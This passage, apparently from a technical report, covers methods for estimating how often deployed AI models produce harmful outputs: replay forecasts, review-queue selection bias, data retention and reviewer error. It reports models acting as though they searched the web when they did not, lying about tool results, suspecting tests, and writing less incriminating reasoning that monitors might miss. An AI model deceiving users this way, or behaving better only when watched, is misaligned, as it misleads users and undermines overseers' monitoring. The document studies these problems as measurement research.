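OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the replay system and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes used to check them. The main results use these later predictions.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases it studied. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a 1.5-fold error would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were around tenfold or larger. For GPT-5.4, the worst error was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

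The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not significantly more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. But looking only at categories with changes that large favours replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in each of them. The developer also cannot know beforehand which categories these will be.

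Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, which use real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Replay looked better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, it got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold, while Challenging Prompts got 7 right. When smaller changes were included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. This supports the worry that tests built from old failures give little information about how a new model will behave in ordinary use.

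The two methods of comparison sometimes disagreed. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Category | Replay | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 100.3 → 92.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |

For sexual content, the replay rate fell while the real rate rose. The real rate is the right standard for judging a forecast, but it may be the wrong one for judging the effect of changing the model, because the conversations changed too.

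Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. They measured flaws in the replay itself by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and comparing the results with its real rates. They measured the effect of changed conversations by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own period. Flaws in the replay caused most of the largest errors. Without those flaws, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

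That remaining error implies that the same model can have a rate up to about 2.5 times as high on one period's conversations as on another's, which is enough to hide a halving of harm in an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Some of the difference may be due to chance or to the earlier answers in the conversations, which came from different models.

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, but they have not yet built this into the method.

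OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a later use of replay. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol answer conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment and compared the result with a replay by GPT-5.5 itself rather than with real traffic. Flaws that affect both replays equally largely cancel out. OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content on average, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for testing several categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to change by chance.

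When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold. This suggests that the replay had improved, but it does not test a forecast. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the system too much.

### When the model uses tools

A model that uses tools to edit files or send network requests is harder to replay, because its next step depends on what the tools return. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the replay is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

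The imitator received the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a replayed continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. It picked the replay 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator had none of these resources, the judge picked the replay 11.6% of the time.

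### Whether models recognise a replay

A model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test than when it looks like real use. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations. By this measure, replayed conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did.

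OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a less reassuring result for coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed the same 54,218 tasks from OpenAI staff. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The figure for the original traffic was 0.76%, but that traffic came from a mix of models, so comparing it with the replays does not isolate the effect of replay.

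A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. If Astra behaved better because it more often suspected a test, the improvement in real use would be smaller. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test, and the fall was then about 57%.

This check still compares the models on the same tasks, because it removes a task for both models. If it had dropped only the answers in which a model suspected a test, each model would have been left with a different set of tasks. But the check cannot detect suspicions that a model does not write down. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so the monitor, which relies on that reasoning, might have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

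### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could be used instead. Both work at OpenAI, so they could check the results against real traffic. They used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

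In Williams and colleagues' analysis of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider using WildChat could therefore estimate roughly how common a behaviour is, but would have only weak evidence that a particular update reduced it.

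The age of the conversations matters most for newer uses of AI. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected to tool use, such as lying about tool results, as for the others. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

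Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which cannot share their users' chats. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They are unsure why. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures.

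## Assumptions about which outputs get reviewed

Replay does not use the review queue, but a developer who estimates the effect of training from the queue needs random assignment and five assumptions about how outputs reach reviewers.

| Assumption | What it requires | Can the developer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection exchangeability | Among outputs of one version with the same signal, being reviewed is unrelated to being harmful | Not from the reviewers' labels alone |
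| Positivity | Every signal value that occurs under a version has some chance of review under that version | Yes, from counts and the review rules |
| A complete signal | The developer records what decided review, for every output, and doesn't mix different scales | Mostly, from logs |
| No effect of observation | Logging or reviewing an output does not change it | Only with an experiment |
| No hidden link through the queue | Busy periods do not change the mix of reviewed outputs in ways nobody recorded | Partly, from dates and queue lengths |

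Zivich and Lu write selection exchangeability as Yᵃ ⫫ Sᵃ, given A = a and Xᵃ. Positivity requires Pr(S = 1 | A = a, Xᵃ = x) > 0 for every signal value x that can occur under version a. The other three assumptions rarely cause problems in a vaccine trial, but they easily can in a review queue.

### Reviewers who choose what to open

In the worked example, reviewers labelled a random half of the flagged outputs. Suppose instead that they see a list of the new version's 10,000 flagged outputs, with a short preview of each, and open the ones that look worst. Of these outputs, 4,000 are harmful. The reviewers open 70% of the harmful ones and about 37% of the harmless ones, or 2,800 and 2,200. Harm then appears in 56% of the flags they open, although the true share is 40%. The new version's estimated harmful-output rate becomes:

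0.01 × 56% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.758%

If reviewers still read the old version's flags at random, its estimate stays at 0.796%. The estimated fall shrinks from 0.198 points to 0.038.

The error doesn't cancel even if reviewers treat both versions the same way. Suppose they also open 70% of the old version's harmful flags and fill the rest of their 10,000 reviews with harmless ones. Then 42% of the flags they open for the old version are harmful, instead of 30%, and the old version's estimate rises to 1.036%. The estimated fall is 0.278 percentage points, which is 40% too large.

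A simple rule describes the distortion. If q₁ is the chance that reviewers open a harmful output and q₀ the chance that they open a harmless one with the same signal, then:

odds of harm among reviewed outputs = true odds × q₁/q₀

Harm is rare among unflagged outputs, so the harm rate reviewers find there is roughly the true rate multiplied by the ratio of a harmful output's chance of review to a harmless one's. If reviewers were twice as likely to open a harmful unflagged output as a harmless one, they would find harm in 0.4% of their unflagged reviews instead of 0.2%. If this happened only with the new version, the estimated improvement would disappear.

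Reviewers don't always see the worst cases. At Microsoft, people may review flagged material when an automated review was not confident enough, so they probably see many borderline cases. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says that the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, may go to human reviewers, which is closer to the constructed example. Neither rule violates selection exchangeability if the developer records the confidence or severity grade that determined whether an output was reviewed and includes it in the signal.

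User reports can cause the same problem. Suppose reviewers read a random 5% of unflagged outputs and also everything that users report, but the analyst records them all as just "unflagged". Users report 5% of the old version's harmful unflagged outputs, 10% of the new version's, and no harmless ones. The estimated rates become 0.98% for the old version and 0.97% for the new one, which hides almost all of the improvement. Recording "reported" as a separate signal value corrects the estimates.

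Staff may also open an output for reasons that no signal captures. A reviewer who finds one harmful answer might read everything else in the account, or might go back to the pyrotechnics answer because of a message the user sent a week later. If the system logs the reason for each review, the analyst can use only the labels from outputs that the system drew at random. This requires reviewers to finish every output drawn for them, because if they skip long or disturbing ones, the labeled outputs are no longer a random sample.

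Labels alone cannot show whether selection exchangeability holds. The reviewers in the example opened 5,000 flags and found 2,800 harmful outputs. They would have produced the same records by opening a random half of the 10,000 flags if 5,600 of the 10,000 were harmful.

Other records can reveal that reviewers did not choose flagged outputs at random. If they open the worst-looking outputs first, the share found harmful should fall over a shift. The flagged outputs they open may also be longer than the ones they skip, or more often about certain topics. But a steady harm rate and similar lengths would not prove that the choice was random, because reviewers may choose based on something nobody recorded.

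A more direct test is to read a random sample of the flagged outputs that reviewers did not open. In the example, 1,200 of these 5,000 outputs are harmful, so a sample of 100 would contain about 24 harmful outputs, compared with about 56 if selection exchangeability held.

Reviewing a larger share of the flagged outputs would help because fewer would remain unread but, as before, more traffic would not help if reviewers chose from it in the same way.

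Selection exchangeability is enough for the correction, but other assumptions can sometimes replace it. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) works out when researchers can recover an effect for a whole population from a selected part of it, if the probabilities of treatment and selection are restricted to certain forms. Without such restrictions, a developer can still bound the error by assuming how strongly unrecorded factors affect review and harm, as *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (2018) proposes for epidemiology.

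### Outputs that nobody reads

If a developer never sends unflagged outputs to reviewers, positivity fails, however many flags the reviewers read.

One shortcut is to assume that unflagged outputs are harmless. In the worked example, this gives harm rates of 0.6% for the old version and 0.4% for the new one, a fall of 0.20 percentage points. This estimate is almost correct, but only because unflagged outputs happen to be harmful at the same rate in both versions. In the earlier case where 0.5% of the new version's unflagged outputs were harmful, the total harm rate rose by 0.10 points, but the developer would still report a fall of 0.20 points because the reviews of flagged outputs would be the same.

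A regression can hide the fact that no low-scoring outputs were reviewed, because the software will usually predict their harm rate without a warning. Suppose reviewers read only outputs that score 0.5 or more, and find harm in 10% of those scoring 0.5 and 50% of those scoring 0.9. A logistic curve through these two points predicts harm in 1.2% of outputs that score 0.1. If most outputs score about 0.1 and the true harm rate among them is 0.2%, the prediction is six times the true rate.

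The adapted method makes a weaker assumption about reviews than standard g-computation does. Zivich and Lu's proof for the standard method requires every signal value to have some chance of review under both versions. For each version, the adapted method requires this only for the signal values that version produces. If safety training introduces a type of answer that the old version never gave, such as a refusal with links to support services, the developer doesn't need outputs of that type from the old version.

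To check positivity, the developer can count outputs and reviews for every combination of version and signal. A combination with outputs but no reviews may violate positivity, or it may have gone unreviewed by chance. If each output has a 5% chance of review, a combination with ten outputs would have no reviews about 60% of the time. The developer can check the review rules to see whether the chance of review was zero. Even if it wasn't, the developer needs more reviews or has to merge the combination with a similar one and assume that their harm rates match. Zivich and Lu make the related point that proving the data could in principle determine an effect does not guarantee that an analyst can estimate it.

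### Classifiers that change

A developer may retrain its classifier when it releases a new model. If the classifier changes exactly when the version does, the calculation from counts still works, because each version's estimate uses only its own signals and reviews. A flag can therefore mean different things for the two versions. Combining outputs scored by different classifiers causes problems.

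Suppose the developer switches to a retrained classifier halfway through the new version's million outputs. The retrained classifier flags many more outputs, but reviewers have time to read only 2,500 flagged outputs from each half. They also read 5% of the unflagged outputs.

| New version's outputs | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Harmful among flagged | 2,000 | 2,500 |
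| Flags reviewed | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Harmful among reviewed flags | 1,000 | 250 |
| Unflagged | 495,000 | 475,000 |
| Harmful among unflagged | 990 | 490 |

Each half contains 2,990 harmful outputs, as expected from an unchanged model. But if the analyst puts all flags in one category, 25% of the reviewed flags are harmful, compared with 15% of all 30,000 flags. The new version's estimated rate is then 0.898% instead of 0.598%, and the training appears to have increased harm by 0.10 points. This happens because the category mixes two kinds of flag, and reviewers read a larger share of the kind that is more often harmful. The analyst can correct this by treating "flagged by the original classifier" and "flagged by the retrained classifier" as separate signal values, and doing the same for unflagged outputs.

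A regression with one coefficient for the score needs scores on a common scale, because 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. The analyst can fit a separate regression for each classifier or rescore the old outputs with the new classifier. Even after rescoring, the analyst has to keep the original score in the regression because it determined which outputs people read.

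Suppose the retrained classifier rescores the old version's outputs and clears 10,000 of the 20,000 flagged outputs, including 1,000 harmful ones. Reviewers had read half of these 10,000 outputs but only 5% of the outputs that were never flagged. An analyst who uses only the new scores would find harm in 1.1% of the reviewed outputs that are unflagged under those scores, although the true rate among all outputs unflagged under those scores is 0.3%. The old version's estimated rate of harmful outputs would double, from 0.796% to 1.596%.

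The developer can catch unannounced changes to the classifier by running the live version on the same stored outputs every week and checking whether the scores change. The developer should also count outputs that have no score, for example because the classifier timed out, and give them their own signal value.

### Counts instead of text

The developer needs the text of only the reviewed outputs. In the calculation from counts, an unreviewed output adds one to the number of outputs from its version and one to the number with its signal. Twelve counts are enough for the worked example's two million outputs: the numbers of outputs, reviews and harmful reviewed outputs in each of the four groups.

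The same is true of Zivich and Lu's equations. An unreviewed output drops out of the equations that fit the harm model, and predicting its harm requires only its version and signal. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) describes a more general adjustment formula with a similar property, in that all but one of its quantities come from the selected sample.

A developer could therefore count each output when the model produces it, then delete the text. If the developer also adjusts for prompt features, it has to keep a separate count for each combination of version, features and signal. To calculate a standard error that accounts for repeat users, it also needs counts for each user.

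A developer that keeps only a tally cannot rescore deleted text, divide outputs into finer categories later, or read an output that turns out to matter. It therefore has to choose the signal categories in advance and draw its random sample before the text is deleted.

### What retention rules leave behind

Developers often retain more data about flagged outputs than about others. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged chats on consumer plans for up to two years and their safety classification scores for up to seven years. The article gives no retention period for the scores of unflagged chats. A developer that kept only flagged records could later count the old version's 20,000 flagged outputs but not the other 980,000, so it could not calculate the share of outputs that were flagged.

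Users can also delete chats before anyone reviews them. Anthropic removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, although it may keep chats longer to enforce its policy. If malicious users delete a larger share of their chats than other users do, a sample drawn after those deletions will contain too few harmful outputs. Counting outputs as they are produced would show how many were later deleted, but not how many of those were harmful.

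Anthropic has changed its data retention rules several times in 2026 for business customers whose data it previously did not store. From 9 June, it required 30 days of retention for its most capable models and longer for flagged content. Anthropic said this was partly because some attacks, such as submitting hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, are visible only across many requests. Under this rule, a retrained classifier could rescore 40-day-old outputs only if they had been flagged. The developer could avoid this problem by running the old and retrained classifiers side by side before switching.

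In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Until it was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The system entered public beta on 23 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that automated monitoring creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, when it detects a possible threat. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, so Anthropic might need the provider's help even to obtain counts.

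OpenAI still offers zero data retention to eligible business customers. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, but its staff cannot read the content, even when it is flagged. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

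OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that, until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check the claim that the system finds these patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

These arrangements can supply the signal without harm labels. The developer's staff cannot review outputs from most of this traffic, so positivity fails. Suppose 60% of traffic comes from consumers and 40% from businesses with zero retention, and the training lowers the harmful-output rate by 0.30 points for consumers and 0.05 points for businesses. Across all traffic, the rate falls by 0.20 points. A developer that can review only consumer outputs would estimate a fall of 0.30 points, which is correct for consumers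 but too large for all traffic.

Customers could provide some labels. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a system in which the customer's security team reviews flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. These reviews don't cover unflagged outputs, and each customer's team may judge harm differently. OpenAI lets customers share content to appeal a decision, clarify legitimate activity or support an investigation. If most of them share it to appeal, the shared content will contain less harm than the flagged content they keep private.

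An automated grader inside the customer's environment could label a random sample of outputs and return only the totals. This would restore positivity without exposing the text to the developer's staff, if the developer accepted the grader's labels as final. Neither company's announcement describes such a sample.

Changes in retention rules also affect comparisons over time. If a developer could review a customer's outputs in July but not in October, it could estimate that customer's harm rate only for the version in use in July. Comparing the July and October versions across all reviewable traffic would then mix the effect of the training with the effect of a change in whose outputs the developer could review.

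### When observation changes the output

The correction uses reviewed outputs to represent unreviewed ones, so review must not alter the outputs being reviewed. Reviewing an output after the user has received it can't alter it, but reviewing it beforehand might. If reviewers blocked every harmful output they read, none of the reviewed outputs that reached users would be harmful, and the method would estimate a harm rate of zero for all traffic.

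Logging can also change the outputs themselves. A model that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test might also behave better if its instructions mention monitoring. Users might ask for different things if they see a notice that staff could read the conversation. In both cases, the logged outputs would no longer represent the unlogged ones.

Anthropic states that the storage, encryption and review options in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards do not "change model behavior". This claim is about the product's design, so people may still use the model differently under different settings.

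A developer can test for such effects by randomly varying whether it logs conversations, or whether users see a notice, and comparing the share of outputs that a real-time classifier flags in each group. Comparing customers who chose zero retention with those who didn't would not be a substitute, because different kinds of customers, such as banks and games studios, send different prompts. A difference in the flagged share between the randomised groups would show that logging or the notice had an effect. Equal shares would be some evidence against an effect, but the classifier might miss a change in harm.

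### Queues and staffing

Reviewers have limited time, so an output's chance of review depends on how many other outputs are waiting. This causes bias if the harm rate also changes with that number and the analyst ignores the date.

Suppose the new version's 10,000 flags arrive over two weeks, and reviewers can read 2,000 a week:

| | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,000 | 8,000 |
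| Harmful flags | 1,400 (70%) | 2,600 (32.5%) |
| Flags reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful among reviewed | 1,400 | 650 |

Pooling the weeks gives a harm rate of 51% among reviewed flags, but the true rate is 40%. The estimated effect of the training falls from 0.198 to 0.086 points, even though reviewers chose at random within each week. Calculating the rate separately for each week and weighting it by that week's number of flags gives the correct 40%. The developer can check for this problem by plotting the daily chance of review against the daily harm rate among reviewed flags.

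If reviewers read the highest-scoring flagged outputs first and stop when the shift ends, the lowest-scoring ones have no chance of review on busy days. Recording the exact score can preserve selection exchangeability, but positivity still fails below the score at which reviewers stopped. Reserving part of each shift for randomly chosen outputs avoids this.

Two versions can also share a limited number of reviewers. In the worked example, the versions together produce 30,000 flags, and reviewers read half of them, or 15,000. If the new version answered all two million prompts, there would be 20,000 flags, and the same team could read 75%. If the old version answered them all, there would be 40,000, and the team could read 37.5%. Whether an output "would be reviewed under the new version" therefore depends on which version answers the other prompts, so the net treatment difference is ambiguous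 unless the developer specifies the staffing and the split of traffic. The whole-traffic effect doesn't have this problem because it depends on whether outputs are harmful, not on whether anyone reads them.

Monitoring across conversations also links outputs to each other. Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of traffic, so a user's later requests could change the signal for an earlier output. An output flagged on day 20 would count as unflagged on day 10 and flagged on day 30. The developer can keep the categories consistent by recording every output's signal the same number of days after the model produced it. The developer should also keep the signal each output had when it was drawn for review.

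Such flags may also arrive in groups. Suppose the new version's 5,000 reviewed flags came from 100 cases of 50 outputs each, and the outputs in each case were either all harmful or all harmless. The reviewers would in effect have 100 independent observations, so the standard error of the harm rate among flags would be 4.9 percentage points instead of 0.7. That alone would add about 0.05 points of uncertainty to the new version's harmful-output rate, more than the standard error of 0.031 points for the whole comparison in the original example.

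## Assumptions about how reviewers judge outputs

Reviewers mislabel some outputs even when they read a random sample. The adapted method treats every label as true, so their mistakes affect the estimated harmful-output rate. Mistakes that are equally common for both versions partly cancel when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, but if mistakes become more or less common after the training, they can hide a real effect or create a false one.

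### How wrong labels change the estimate

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer labels harmless, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. If p is the true harm rate among the outputs reviewed, then:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

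observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly label 1% of harmless ones as harmful, and label 5% of a sample as harmful overall. The corrected rate is 0.04/0.89, or about 4.5%. If the developer assumes a false-positive rate higher than the observed rate, the corrected rate is negative, which is a sign that the assumption is wrong or the sample is too small.

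If reviewers have the same sensitivity and specificity for both versions, subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the false positives:

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

With the error rates above, the developer would see 89% of the true change. Equal error rates shrink the measured effect, but they don't reverse it unless the reviewers do worse than chance.

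The cancellation can fail if reviewers find flagged outputs harder to judge than unflagged ones. In the worked example, the old version has 14,000 harmless flagged outputs per million and the new one has 6,000. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 5% of these as harmful, whichever version produced them, and make no other mistakes. That adds 700 harmful outputs per million to the old version's estimate and 300 to the new one's, so the estimated fall is 0.238 percentage points instead of 0.198. The developer can avoid this by correcting for reviewer error separately in the flagged and unflagged groups before averaging.

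Reviewer errors distort the estimate more when they differ between versions. Suppose reviewers correctly label every flagged output and every harmful unflagged output, but their false-positive rate on unflagged outputs is 0.1% for the old version and 0.3% for the new one.

| Unflagged outputs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 49,000 | 49,500 |
| Harmful and labelled harmful | 98 | 99 |
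| Harmless but labelled harmful | 49 | 148 |
| Observed harm rate | 0.300% | 0.499% |
| Estimated harmful-output rate, with flagged outputs included | 0.894% | 0.894% |

About 100 extra mistakes in 49,500 reviews are enough to make the estimated effect of the training disappear, because each reviewed output represents 20 outputs in the traffic.

The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true rates if the developer uses a false positive rate of 0.1% for the old version and 0.3% for the new one. Using the average of 0.2% for both gives estimates of 0.698% and 0.697%, which still don't show the improvement. Measuring error rates this low takes a lot of outputs whose true labels are known. Given 1,000 known harmless outputs from each version, the reviewers would wrongly label about one from the old version and three from the new as harmful. The standard error of the difference between the two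 error rates would be about 0.2 points, as large as the training's effect. With 10,000 outputs from each version, it would be about 0.06 points.

Missed harm distorts the result in the other direction. If the reviewers made no false positives but their sensitivity on unflagged outputs fell from 90% to 60%, the estimate would fall from 0.776% to 0.519%. This drop of 0.258 percentage points would be 30% too large.

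### Standards that shift as harm becomes rarer

If safety training makes harmful outputs rarer, that could itself change the errors reviewers make. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from the 351st trial onwards. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they would not have called blue at the start. Students who saw a constant mix did not change their standard.

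Another of the paper's seven studies had the same result with a judgment closer to content review. In it, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The shift was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked them to judge the same colour the same way throughout. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent participants weakened the effect but did not remove it. A sudden drop in blue dots, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a new model, had about the same effect as a gradual one. In an article on Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said that being aware of the problem was not enough to prevent it and that nobody yet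 knew what would.

If content reviewers behave like these students, successful safety training would lead them to label more harmless outputs as harmful, and the developer would underestimate the improvement.

But more research suggests the opposite. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage. People missed a larger share of the weapons when 2% of bags contained weapons than when 50% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more in such experiments. The effect can be even stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more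 than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The average shift in how much evidence they needed was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

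Both lines of research therefore describe a change in the threshold for saying "yes". Loosening the threshold, as in the blue-dot experiment, raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, while tightening it lowers both.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn if each answer was right. They analysed data from 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. People then called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the original study, but called fewer dots blue when they got feedback.

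Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback see that most of their mistakes are false alarms, and become more cautious about saying "yes". A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that the standard did not loosen in people who had just completed the trials with feedback.

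*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference abstract, reports the same split in a search for a letter T among Ls. When the target became rarer, misses rose among the 106 people who received feedback, while the 98 who received none made more false alarms but showed no reliable change in misses. Caruso and colleagues review studies of more practical tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells. In those studies, withholding feedback removed the tendency to miss rare targets but did not reliably loosen people's standards.

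Content reviewers often get no immediate feedback, so when they judge short answers, their standard seems more likely to loosen or stay the same than to tighten. Reading a long conversation for one harmful passage is more like visual search, where misses may matter more. These experiments did not involve model outputs, and most changed the share of targets much more sharply than a model update would, so they show that a shift is possible but not how large it would be.

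The direction also depends on how common harm is among the outputs that reviewers read. This share can rise even when harm in traffic falls. In the worked example, 30% of the old version's flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 40% of the new version's. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, participants became less willing to call ambiguous dots blue. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs might therefore become more lenient after the training, while those who read mainly unflagged outputs might not change.

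### Disagreement between experts

The clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI's October 2025 update agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

To see how this could change an estimated effect, suppose each clinician is wrong with probability e, independently of the others and regardless of whether the response is desirable. Two clinicians agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 71% to 77% then implies that each is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time.

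With an error rate of 15%, a true fall in undesired responses from 40% to 20% would appear in the clinicians' labels as a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of a third instead of a half. If clinicians made errors this often on ordinary conversations, false positives would far outnumber the rare harmful outputs. But clinicians would probably agree much more often on ordinary conversations than on these difficult ones.

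Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent random errors. For example, clinicians may disagree about how directive a response should be, in which case a new model that gives more direct advice would please only some of them. The agreement rate does not show whether clinicians' errors were equally common for the old and new models. OpenAI's announcement does not state whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

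### Errors of automated graders

A grader model that scores each output separately keeps no record of earlier outputs, so the rarity of harmful outputs alone can't shift its standard. Its error rates can still change if the training changes the style of the outputs.

Suppose a grader misses 10% of harmful answers that are plainly worded and 40% of those that begin with an apology. If training raises the share of harmful answers that begin with an apology from 20% to 80%, the grader's sensitivity falls from 84% to 66%. The developer would then measure a 21% fall in harmful answers even if their true rate had not changed. These numbers are invented, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apology alone can sway a model's safety verdict, which makes the mechanism plausible.

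Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, measured an error of this kind on 1.25 million comments from news sites by comparing graders' labels with those of human raters. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 12% of the non-toxic comments as toxic when they did not contain "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% when they contained four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

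People write "you" more often deep in a thread, because they are answering someone. Haiku's labels therefore showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while the human labels showed it falling by 0.12. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" throughout a sample of the comments, this distortion shrank by two-thirds.

They also prove a general version of the result about equal and unequal errors. Errors unrelated to the groups being compared can only shrink a difference if the grader does better than chance, but errors that vary between the groups can create or reverse one. The groups in their study were levels of a thread, but for a developer they would be versions of a model.

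The usual correction, which divides an estimate by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, reverses the shrinkage caused by equal error rates but also magnifies any false difference caused by unequal ones. When Yue and Vance applied it to Haiku's false trend, using a single pair of error rates for all comments, the trend grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

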